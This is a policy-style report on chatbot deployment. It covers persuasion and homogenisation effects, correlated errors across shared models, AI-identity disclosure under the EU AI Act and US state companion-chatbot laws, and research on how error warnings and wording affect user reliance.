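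The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican out of the second round of the mayoral election. Claude suggested that she vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of another Democrat, Nithya Raman. That is a reasonable reply to a direct question, but giving it to enough voters with the same aim could decide which candidates advance.

Commercial slants may be easier to deliver than political ones, because customers raise the subject themselves. Nearly every conversation with the insurer's chatbot is about health care, so it can often list the insurer's own pharmacy first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100,000 members ask where to fill a prescription and this ordering leads 2% of them to switch to that pharmacy. The insurer gains 2,000 customers, even though every answer is accurate and names several pharmacies. Training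 the chatbot to sell more could do further damage if it also made the answers less accurate, as happened in the political experiments.

### More similar ideas and writing

A chatbot can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several experiments that bear on this. Doshi and Hauser found that writers who could use ideas from a model wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike. Padmakumar and He found less variety among argumentative essays when people wrote with a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models preserved the core content but made the writing more uniform and less complex.

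*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people using ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike, probably because the model suggested similar ones to different people. Each user saw a longer list and had no reason to suspect that the group's ideas were less varied.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* concludes that controlled studies only partly support the claim that language models make writing more homogeneous. Greater similarity is a loss where there are several good answers and a chatbot keeps offering the same one, but not where there is one right answer, such as the deadline for an appeal.

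If the chatbot drafts a hypothetical 5,000 appeal letters to the insurer each year from the same outline, the staff who read them may begin to skim and miss the one fact that distinguishes a member's case. The chatbot could ask each member what is unusual about their case and put that first in the letter.

### Weaker sources of human knowledge

Chatbots depend on people who investigate, write and publish. If readers get what they need from a chatbot's summary, the publisher may lose the visits that pay for its work, and later chatbots will have less to draw on. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that people are less likely to click on links when search results include an AI summary. Millions of missed clicks could close a local newspaper, even though no single one does any damage.

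It is unclear which publishers would lose most. *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer* cites some evidence that language models favour large international news sites over local ones. In Gardner's election test, however, local and regional outlets supplied 17% of citations and national outlets 10.8%. Local newspapers could suffer even if chatbots cite them often, because a citation earns them little if readers don't click on it.

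Chatbots may not leave users themselves worse informed in the short run. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots improved people's political knowledge as much as Google Search did. However, other research suggests that learning from summaries may be shallower.

The insurer relies on a smaller store of knowledge in the same way. Its telephone staff learn which clauses confuse members, and patients explain plans to one another in online forums. If members take all these questions to the chatbot, the staff get less practice and patients stop posting in the forums. The insurer could preserve some of this knowledge by having experienced staff read a sample of conversations each week and rewrite the plan pages that confuse members.

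### How much one company can answer for

Some of these harms depend on what other companies deploy. A patient choosing a health plan might ask three insurers' chatbots whether their plans cover a treatment. All three plans cover it, but each chatbot has a 5% chance of wrongly saying no.

| | Chance that all three are wrong |
|---|---|
| Three models with independent errors | 1 in 8,000 |
| Two insurers share a model and its errors | 1 in 400 |
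| All three share a model and its errors | 1 in 20 |

Suppose three insurers all cover a treatment, and each one's chatbot wrongly tells patients 5% of the time that it isn't covered. If two of the insurers share a model and always make the same errors, while the third's errors are independent, a patient who asks all three will get three wrong answers 0.25% of the time. If the third insurer adopts the shared model, its own error rate stays at 5%, but the chance of three wrong answers rises twentyfold, to 5%. Real insurers load different documents into their chatbots, so their errors would overlap less than this.

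The third insurer could argue that it should be responsible only for its own chatbot's answers. It may not know which model its competitors use, and it cannot change their decisions. If the only alternative is wrong 8% of the time, choosing it for the sake of variety would give the insurer's members 60% more wrong answers. Withdrawing the chatbot might achieve nothing, since members could ask ChatGPT instead.

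The opposing argument is that if every company reasons this way, none is held accountable for the harm they cause together. A factory cannot excuse its share of a river's pollution by pointing to the factories upstream. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared scoring system can look like the best choice to each organisation and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would. The UN Guiding Principles cover contributing to harm as well as causing it.

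The second argument is more convincing, but it doesn't make every company equally responsible. A company should answer fully for its own chatbot's errors, however many people receive them. For harms it contributes to alongside other companies, its responsibility should grow with its reach and with what it can find out and change. The developer of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can study its effect on an election. An insurer can do much less, but it can ask its supplier what errors other customers have reported and exchange such reports with other insurers.

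De la Fuente and colleagues divide the work similarly. They ask developers to work with election officials and close the language gap. They ask officials to keep their pages current and readable by the software that chatbots use for search, and they ask lawmakers to encourage transparency and independent testing.

### Measures within a company's reach

Testing many answers together can reveal slants that no single answer shows. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version recommends the insurer's own pharmacy 52% of the time instead of 50%, the insurer would need about 10,000 answers from each version. A member would never notice such a small change, but software can collect that many answers quickly. The insurer should compare results by language and age group, and ask the same question in the many ways members word it.

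Outsiders can run such tests too. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers, so independent auditors could detect a change by repeating the same prompts. Chara Podimata, who worked on an MIT study of chatbots' election answers, told Tech Brew that researchers should run similar studies at every US election (republished in Fortune, 2025).

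On contested questions, a company can have its chatbot offer several answers, but each should include the main positions. Giving half the users one slant and the rest the opposite slant would look balanced overall but mislead everyone. For writing, the chatbot could suggest a few quite different approaches. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several assistants with different roles may show writers a wider range of possibilities than one would, but might also distract them. When the facts are settled, as when a health plan member asks about a copayment, the chatbot should give one correct answer.

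Links let users check an answer and send some readers to the people who did the original work, but they do not make the answer correct. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between the sources a model cited and its accuracy. Chatbots also often omit the most useful link. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. An insurer can build the right link into its chatbot, so that every coverage answer links to the relevant clause of the plan.

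Outside researchers also need to know what people ask chatbots, or their test questions may not resemble ordinary use. The *LLM Civic Discourse* primer calls for long-term monitoring, open datasets and large studies of how people use chatbots. An insurer could publish how many questions it receives on each topic and in each language, the error rate its staff found in each, and the date of every model change, leaving out any group small enough for someone to be identified. It should not publish members' conversations, which contain medical details.

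## Telling people that they are talking to a machine

An insurer's chat window carries the company's logo, greets members by name and replies within seconds, so some members will assume that a clerk is typing. They may believe that someone has looked at their file, will remember what they said, or could make an exception for them. An identity notice corrects this mistake by telling members that they are talking to a machine. A content filter does not correct it, because a friendly greeting contains nothing to block.

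A company that deploys a chatbot has to decide whether users need a notice, when and where to show it, what it should say and how often to repeat it. EU law has governed these decisions since August 2026. US states have passed their own laws, many for companion chatbots. Researchers disagree about whether repeated reminders help lonely users or hurt them.

### The EU rule and its status

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots, and other AI systems that interact directly with people, so that users learn they are dealing with AI. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, including to chatbots released before that date. Providers of existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark generated content in a machine-readable way, but that extension did not apply to the duty to inform users.

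The duty falls on the provider, here the insurer, and continues after release. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if people use the chatbot's output in the EU, though the European Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough on its own. A US insurer that sells plans to people living in Ireland would have to comply, but one whose only user in the EU is a member on holiday probably would not.

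A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical insurer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two limits applies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority.

The Commission published its non-binding guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026. In a cover note of the same date, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), officials explained that the guidelines would be formally adopted once all the language versions were ready, and would apply only from then. Their public page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted but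 gives no date for formal adoption. When last updated, on 5 November, the page offered the English text and 22 translations, which together cover every official EU language except Romanian. Formal adoption may well have followed, but this is unconfirmed. Companies gain nothing by waiting for it, because their duty comes from the Act rather than the guidelines.

### Whether users need a notice

The rule covers two-way exchanges between a person and an AI system. It does not cover a fixed out-of-office email, which involves no AI, or a reply that a clerk writes with AI's help and then sends. But a company is not exempt just because its staff could step in. On the Commission's reading, an AI-drafted reply is exempt only if a person has properly reviewed and sent it and is the one mainly dealing with the customer. If the insurer's clerks approved 200 drafts an hour (an invented figure), they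 would spend an average of 18 seconds on each, and a regulator could reasonably doubt that they were reviewing them properly.

The Act makes an exception when the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. A provider that relies on the exception must identify the system's foreseeable users, then judge what an average member of that group would notice. The Commission would limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". People may know that chatbots exist without recognising one, especially if it writes like a person or has a human face as its profile picture. A provider also cannot use the exception if the system's users could include children, older people or others who may be less likely to notice that they are interacting with AI.

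A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies for the exception, but a chatbot on a company's help page typically does not. The insurer's members include teenagers on a parent's plan and people in their eighties, so its chatbot needs a notice, although the insurer could leave the notice off a separate version for trained claims staff.

Telling users that they are talking to a machine is worthwhile even for a product like ChatGPT, which nearly all its users know to be AI. An unnecessary line of text barely inconveniences those users, but a person who needed it and did not get it may act on a serious misunderstanding.

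### When and where to show it

The notice must appear no later than each person's first interaction with the chatbot, and the Commission asks for it at least once at the start of each session. A husband may open an account that his wife used yesterday, and the insurer cannot tell, so a notice at the start of every session is safer than one shown only when the account is created.

The notice must be easy to see and to tell apart from the text around it. A statement that appears only in the terms and conditions, a manual or a buried menu does not count. The Commission recommends placing the notice near the box where people type, possibly with a label that stays visible throughout. On the telephone, the system should state at the start of the call that it is AI. A distinctive tone can help people with poor eyesight but is not enough by itself.

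The insurer should build the notice into its website instead of instructing the language model to introduce itself. A model's wording varies, and it could omit the introduction when a member's first message is urgent. Text in the website's code will appear every time, provided someone tests it on phones and with the screen readers that blind members use.

### What it should say

Providers can choose their own wording as long as it makes clear that the user is not dealing with a human. The Commission's example is "You are interacting with an AI system." It considers vague words such as "assistant" and purely technical statements such as "this system uses LLMs" insufficient. If children may use the chatbot, they have to be able to understand the notice. An insurer that answers questions in Spanish should also give the notice in Spanish.

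The chatbot also has to say that it is a machine whenever someone asks, or when a user seems to think it is a person. If a member ends a message with "I hope your shift finishes soon," for example, the chatbot should correct the mistake. Before release, the insurer could test the chatbot in each language with several dozen direct questions and indirect hints like this one, including some that come late in a long conversation.

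Similar rules apply if the chatbot contacts other people. If the insurer lets the chatbot phone a clinic to book a scan, it should tell the receptionist that it is an AI system and who it is calling for. The receptionist did not choose to use the chatbot and sees no labelled chat window.

### How often to repeat it

For most systems, the Commission thinks that one prominent notice before the first interaction is probably enough. It considers reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings, which include:

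- systems that deal with children, older people, people with disabilities or people with low literacy
- sustained conversations in which users may be distressed or at risk of something like addiction
- financial, legal or health advice, insurance and complaints handling, where users are more likely to be misled
- companion chatbots, to which users may become attached

The insurer's chatbot falls under several items on this list because it discusses insurance, health and complaints with people who may be ill or old. The insurer should therefore plan for reminders, even though it is not offering companionship.

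The guidelines set no interval for repeating the notice. They also warn that people stop seeing notices that are constantly on display, which the Commission calls "banner blindness". A timed reminder would suit the insurer badly, because most questions about a copayment take a few minutes and a member would finish before it appeared. It makes more sense to repeat the notice when something changes, such as when a member returns after a break, moves from a general question to an appeal, or comes back to the chatbot after speaking to a clerk. A small permanent label can cover the time in between.

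### What US states require

Many American chatbot laws are about companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compared the companion laws of 12 states in September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were then in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect during 2027.

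All 12 require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a procedure for detecting users who express suicidal thoughts and directing them to help. They differ on nearly everything else. Some states require a reminder every three hours for minors, others require one every hour, and others set a rule for adults as well, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

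The table compares three of these laws with Adam's Law, a second California statute that protects children.

| | New York, 2025 companion law | California, SB 243 | Washington, HB 2225 | California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | AI that simulates a sustained relationship | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Companion chatbots, defined much as in California | Companion chatbots, with most duties only if children may use them |
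| Notice | At the start, to everyone | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always to known minors | At the start, to everyone; the chatbot may not claim to be human | To children, in language suited to them |
| Interval | Every three hours | Every three hours for known minors | Every three hours, or every hour for minors | Periodically in long conversations |
| Other duties | Crisis procedure | Published crisis procedure; yearly reports from July 2027 | Crisis procedure; no manipulative engagement techniques with minors | Risk assessment, time limits, parental controls, independent audits |
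| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual loss, if greater | Private lawsuits and the attorney general | Public prosecutors, up to $15,000 per affected child; harmed children can also sue |
| In force from | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July |

*Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) contains a reporting duty that is one of the few to produce public evidence. Each company must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous year and describe its procedures. The office will publish the data without identifying information about users. The counts will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean many users in crisis or a detector that reacts to every mention of death.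 They also leave out the cases a company missed.

Oregon's law imposes similar duties and sets damages of $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Tobey and colleagues explain that it also requires companies to give further help, based on clinical best practice, to users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number. Many of the other laws require only a hotline referral.

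### New rules for children

Adam's Law, which California's governor signed on 10 September 2026, replaces SB 243's rule that companies must remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The replacement, printed in full in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a periodic notice in terms a child can understand, along with limits on use. By default, a child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. The chatbot must also have safeguards against claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion.

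The repeal has no delayed start, so it takes effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027, but the new notice and time limits do not begin until 1 July. For those six months, California will apparently have no compulsory break reminder for children. Companies could fill the gap by keeping the old reminder until the new safeguards are ready.

Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that an operator must also either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. For a chatbot in an app, the phone's operating system will usually supply an age bracket. For a chatbot on a website, California's proposed regulations would not accept a user's own statement of age.

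New York enacted a law on 28 October 2026 that bans 12 categories of "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18. These include designs that present a chatbot as human, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

### Whether these laws cover the insurer

Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots that companies use for business purposes such as customer service, but some of the exemptions are narrower than they look. California's covers a bot used "only" for customer service. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) points out that New York's new law exempts a chatbot only if it cannot respond on other topics. If an insurer connects a general-purpose model to its plan documents, the chatbot may also help with homework or discuss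 a break-up. The insurer could then lose the exemption and have to check members' ages.

The insurer therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to keep the chatbot to its subject. This could conflict with its duty to members in distress, because a reply about suicide is arguably outside the purpose of explaining benefits. Bot Mutiny found no ruling or regulation that applies the law to a specific product. A fixed message with a crisis number and an immediate transfer to trained staff seems the best answer, since the chatbot would not be holding a conversation about suicide. It would be perverse for a court to remove the exemption because of that response.

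Even if it is exempt from the companion laws, the insurer may not pass its chatbot off as a person. Since 2019, another California statute has prohibited using a bot to deceive people about its identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Maine passed a broader law in 2025 that requires businesses to tell consumers that they are dealing with a chatbot if they might otherwise think it is human. Some states also restrict the titles a chatbot can use. Since July 2026, Tennessee has banned AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, and Colorado's companion law will place similar limits on chatbots posing as doctors, dietitians or lawyers. An insurer should not give its chatbot a name such as "Nurse Anna" in any state.

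For a national insurer, meeting the strictest state rule everywhere would be simpler than writing a different notice for each state. A clear notice at the start of each session and a permanent label would cost little more in Ohio than in Washington. But the insurer should avoid triggering age checks where it can, because they require members to hand over more personal data.

### Federal law

Congress has not replaced the state laws with a national one. Levy (2026) reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so companies have to follow the state laws unless a court strikes them down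 or Congress overrides them.

State legislators still introduced nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Eight states also sued OpenAI in October under ordinary consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. A company could face the same kind of claim even if it is exempt from every companion chatbot law.

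### The cost of telling customers

Companies have a financial reason to hide what their chatbots are. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones when it did not disclose that it was a machine, but disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%.

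Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same kind of script. The researchers attributed the fall to prejudice against machines, since the chatbot was objectively competent. If they are right, the notice could also hurt customers by putting them off an offer that suited them.

The risk of losing sales is a weak reason for hiding that a chatbot is a machine. Customers may have good reason to treat a machine differently. For example, they may expect a person to take some responsibility for the advice. A company whose sales depend on people mistaking a machine for a human is profiting from a false belief it created.

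The experiment is also old. Its calls were highly structured, and few customers in 2019 had held a fluent conversation with a machine. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly to disclosure, so the reaction has probably weakened as chatbots have become familiar. Someone who opens a chat window expecting a bot may hardly react at all.

Disclosing later in the conversation also reduced the loss of sales, so companies have a reason to delay the notice. Under a rule that said only "tell the customer", a company could wait until the customer had almost agreed to buy. The AI Act prevents this by requiring the notice no later than the first interaction.

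An insurer's incentive to make the notice less clear comes more from staffing costs than from sales. If an insurer had a million chatbot conversations a year and a clear notice raised the share transferred to a person from 3% to 5%, the extra 20,000 transfers would cost $160,000 at $8 each (all invented figures). But some of those members would have had good reason to want a person, so the insurer should look at what they asked for before deciding that the notice is a problem.

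### Whether reminders can do harm

Few people criticize the opening notice, but reminders are more controversial. In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and digital media, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that compulsory reminders may harm the isolated people lawmakers want to protect.

The argument against reminders is that people who seek out a companion chatbot generally know it is software and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it is not a person and will not judge them or repeat what they say, so a reminder might encourage them to rely on it more. A reminder that their one source of comfort is not human could also make people who have nobody else to talk to feel lonelier.

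The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports the first part of this argument. Its participants had agreed to talk to an AI, yet a warm chatbot still left them sadder when conversations ended. Companies would be wrong to expect a one-line disclosure to prevent dependence.

The evidence that reminders cause harm is much weaker. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo reason from earlier studies of how people relate to chatbots, without comparing users who received reminders with users who did not. Reminders could plausibly distress some people, as they predict, but nobody yet knows how many, or whether the distress would last.

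Supporters of reminders can reply that not everyone knows they are talking to a machine. A child, or an adult with dementia, may understand the notice at the start and lose track of it two hours later. The Commission lists such users among those likely to need reminders, and it wants people to remain aware throughout a conversation. A reminder can also give advice, as California's three-hour message does by telling minors to take a break. Most of the laws combine the reminder with other protections, so it may still be useful even if it fails to prevent dependence.

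Supporters of reminders could add that companies should not withhold the truth just because their own product has made it painful. This is persuasive when a user is mistaken, but the duty to correct a false impression does not justify repeatedly reminding someone who already knows the chatbot is a machine. Repeated reminders to such users have to be justified by their effects, which researchers have barely measured.

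The timers are also a poor match for the problem. Someone who chats for five minutes a day, the average in the trial by Fang and colleagues, would never see a three-hour reminder. A person who talks to a companion for two hours every evening, or 14 hours a week, might never see it either. Those who do see it will mostly be in a single very long session, and some of them may be in crisis.

Companies have more freedom over these reminders than they may realise. Laws such as New York's set the longest permitted gap between reminders, so a company can show one early, at a natural pause, to avoid interrupting a distressed user at the three-hour mark. Companies can also largely choose the wording. "I'm an AI, so I can't be there with you tonight. Is there someone you could call?" conveys the same fact as "This is not a human" and also suggests something the user can do. These reminders should not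 replace a crisis referral.

Companies that make companion chatbots could settle much of the dispute over reminders by randomly assigning users to different wordings and timings within the legal limits, then measuring loneliness, distress and use several weeks later. They would need to exclude anyone in crisis. They would also need to let outside researchers publish the results, because a company that benefits from long sessions has an interest in finding that reminders do harm.

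Few of the insurer's members will be attached to a chatbot that explains deductibles, and a brief label is unlikely to upset them. The insurer has more reason to worry that a member will forget that no clerk has read their appeal.

### A failing notice and a passing one

Suppose the insurer's first draft appears beside a photograph of a smiling woman:

> Hi, I'm Sophie, your benefits assistant! This website uses advanced LLM technology to serve you better. By continuing, you accept our Terms of Use.

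The terms explain, on their ninth page, that Sophie is a chatbot. A better version would appear directly above the box where members type:

> You are chatting with an AI system, not a person. It can answer questions about your plan. You can speak to our staff at any time by choosing "Talk to a person".

| First draft | Second draft | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| A woman's name and photograph | No name, and a plain "AI" symbol | The Commission warns against human-like representations that may mislead users |
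| "Assistant" | "AI system, not a person" | Human staff can also be assistants |
| "This website uses" | "You are chatting with" | A general statement about a website does not identify which replies come from AI |
| "LLM technology" | "AI" | Many members will not know the abbreviation, and it does not tell them who is replying |
| Full explanation in the terms | Full statement beside the typing box | Few people read the terms, and the Commission does not accept them as the only notice |
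| Shown once, when the account is created | Shown at the start of each session, with a permanent "AI" label | Several people may share an account, and insurance is a setting where reminders are likely to be necessary |
| English only | In the language the member has chosen | A notice that the member cannot read does not inform them |
| No way to reach staff | A button for reaching a person | Members who would prefer a person can act on the information |

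The guidelines do not require the button, but without it, members who object to talking to a machine can only leave. The guidelines do not forbid a name either, so if the insurer's marketing department insists on "Sophie", the label could read "Sophie (AI)", though a human name makes the notice less clear and does not benefit the member.

Both drafts leave out whether the answers are reliable. That requires a separate warning about errors, because a member who knows that a machine is replying might trust it more than they would trust a clerk.

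The label also has to stay accurate when staff join the conversation. If a clerk named Maria takes over an appeal, the screen should show that a person has joined and replace the "AI" label with her name. If she leaves, the label should change back before the chatbot replies again, or the member may mistake its answer for Maria's decision.

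## Warning people about errors

Users who know they are talking to a machine still do not know which of its answers to check. An error warning tells them that answers may be wrong, or where they tend to be wrong. Most public chatbots carry only a general warning, in small text near the typing box.

### What chatbots tell users now

ChatGPT and Gemini both show a standing warning such as "AI can make mistakes", according to Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. The companies' written terms have given stronger warnings for years. *Natural language processing in the era of large language models* quotes early versions in which OpenAI told users not to treat output as a "sole source of truth" and Google told users of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, not to rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice.

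Warnings in chatbots' answers have become less common. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from several developers 500 medical questions, three times each. They searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one.

| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
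|---|---|
| 2022 (one model) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about medication. Sharma and her colleagues also tested 1,500 medical images and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks too low. Their results for the four 2025 models average about 10%, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type.

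The steep fall in text disclaimers depends on a narrow definition, because Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues did count it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), and found that 97% of 908 answers from four models in July 2025 told the user to consult a professional. For *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked ten chatbots 25 questions about back pain in November 2025 and found a disclaimer or similar advice in 82.8% of the answers. The share was 28% when they supplied scans, though they used only five such cases. By late 2025, then, chatbots rarely said they were not doctors but usually told people to see one. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so current rates may differ.

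Advice to see a doctor gives the user something to do, but it does little to identify urgent cases when nearly every answer includes it. A third of the questions in the test by Reis and colleagues concerned symptoms that people could at first treat themselves, though the models partly compensated by using more urgent language for more serious symptoms. A plain disclaimer may not vary with risk at all. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation, for DeepSeek R1, between how often answers about an eye emergency carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

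Companies may gain from leaving disclaimers out. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, thinks that removing them makes people worry less about false medical advice and so use the chatbots more. The motive is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it. Sharma and her colleagues found that models which read medical images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, so developers may instead have thought disclaimers were less necessary.

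### From noticing a warning to acting on it

Users who notice and understand a warning must still decide that it applies to the answer they are reading, and then act on it. The research review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* distinguishes three results that studies often treat as one. Skepticism means recognising that an answer may need checking. Verification means checking it against another source, which may or may not reveal the error. Reliance means letting the answer affect a decision.

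A warning can make people more skeptical of a chatbot without helping them. A member might doubt the chatbot's answer about a scan but book it anyway because the clinic has a free slot tomorrow. Another might check the plan booklet, read the wrong clause and feel reassured. Someone who distrusts all chatbots might ignore a correct answer without checking anything.

The review concludes that general warnings, which are among the easiest for a company to add, had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment it describes, Spearing and colleagues found that a warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in AI generally but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. Bo and colleagues found that a standing disclaimer could reduce overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Nearly all the studies in the review measure reliance and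 few measure skepticism directly, so it is often unclear why a warning fails.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this familiar warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three deliberately ambiguous cases, then read advice, presented as ChatGPT's, arguing for the other diagnosis. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

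That paper's title overstates its evidence. The margin of error is so wide that the warning could have more than halved or more than doubled the odds of a change. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people give advice in similar experiments, which left little room for a warning to reduce it further. Because each case fitted both diagnoses, the experiment could not show whether the warning helped students reject wrong advice. Members of a health plan, who know less about insurance than these students knew about medicine, might start out more trusting and react differently.

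### More detailed warnings

If a general warning is too vague, companies can explain the risks in more detail. Zhou, Tu and their colleagues tested this approach with 500 US adults. A comparison group of 116 saw only the general warning. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each with a risk, an example of a poor reply to a health question and an explanation of what was wrong. Some of them read about the risks of language models in general and others about risks specific to health. Some in each group also read how the models work. All the participants then looked at the same five health conversations and answered questions about trust.

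| Average on a five-point scale | Standing line only | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the health-specific cards reduced it more than the general ones. Confidence also fell slightly, but that drop could be due to chance. An explanation of how the models work had no clear effect on trust or confidence.

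The written comments help explain why confidence did not rise. Participants often concluded that they should be careful and verify important information, but rarely said what they would verify or how. Zhou and colleagues call this "caution without clear action". They recommend pairing each risk with a next step, and cite an analysis of 127 earlier papers that found frightening messages work better when they also tell people how to respond.

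Confidence is an imperfect measure of success. In the comparison group, the people who knew least about language models were the most trusting and the most confident. Making them less sure of themselves may have been an improvement, but the experiment did not test whether anyone made better decisions. The cards were also a much bigger intervention than a deploying company could use. Participants had to wait five seconds at each card and rate its importance, and few members would put up with that before asking about a copayment.

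The effect also depended on the task. For medical questions and help living with a condition, the cards moved people away from chatbots and towards ordinary search. They had no detectable effect on the preference for chatbots as emotional companions, probably because a warning about factual errors has little to do with why people want company.

### People who always check and people who never do

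The warning "Check important info" relies on users to decide, for each answer, whether to check it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that many do not decide this way. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants earned a little more for each correct answer and could open a web search with one click. They also installed a browser extension that recorded which pages they visited.

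Eighty-two participants checked all six answers on ordinary websites, 63 checked none, and only 54 checked some but not all. People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. Those who trusted chatbots more checked much less, but the study measured trust after the task, so using the chatbot may have affected it.

A general instruction to check may therefore reach mostly people who would have checked anyway. Checking on ordinary websites also did not predict more correct answers, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict. An insurer can avoid that problem by sending members to one authoritative source instead of just telling them to check.

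One result supports specific warnings. Participants visited websites more often, and agreed with the chatbot much less often, when they thought a question was hard for it. But they were poor at judging which questions were hard, so they often rejected correct answers. The insurer knows from its tests which questions are hard for its chatbot, so it could warn members about them. The review also describes research by Cabrera and colleagues in which telling people where an AI system tends to fail helped them detect its errors. This evidence is still limited, and none of the reviewed studies compared how carefully people check different kinds of content.

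A chatbot's tone can also work against a warning. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, half the participants used a warm chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. Its warmth roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer, though their accuracy on those questions did not fall significantly. If an insurer gives its chatbot both a careful warning and a cheerful persona, the persona may partly offset the warning.

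### Doubt in the wording of the answer

A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself, where people are already reading. In an early experiment described in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. Answers that began with words like "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with the system less often and get more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

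Small differences in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on a chatbot's answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people chose to rely on a model's answer, rather than look it up, when the answer opened with different phrases.

| Opening words | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
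| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

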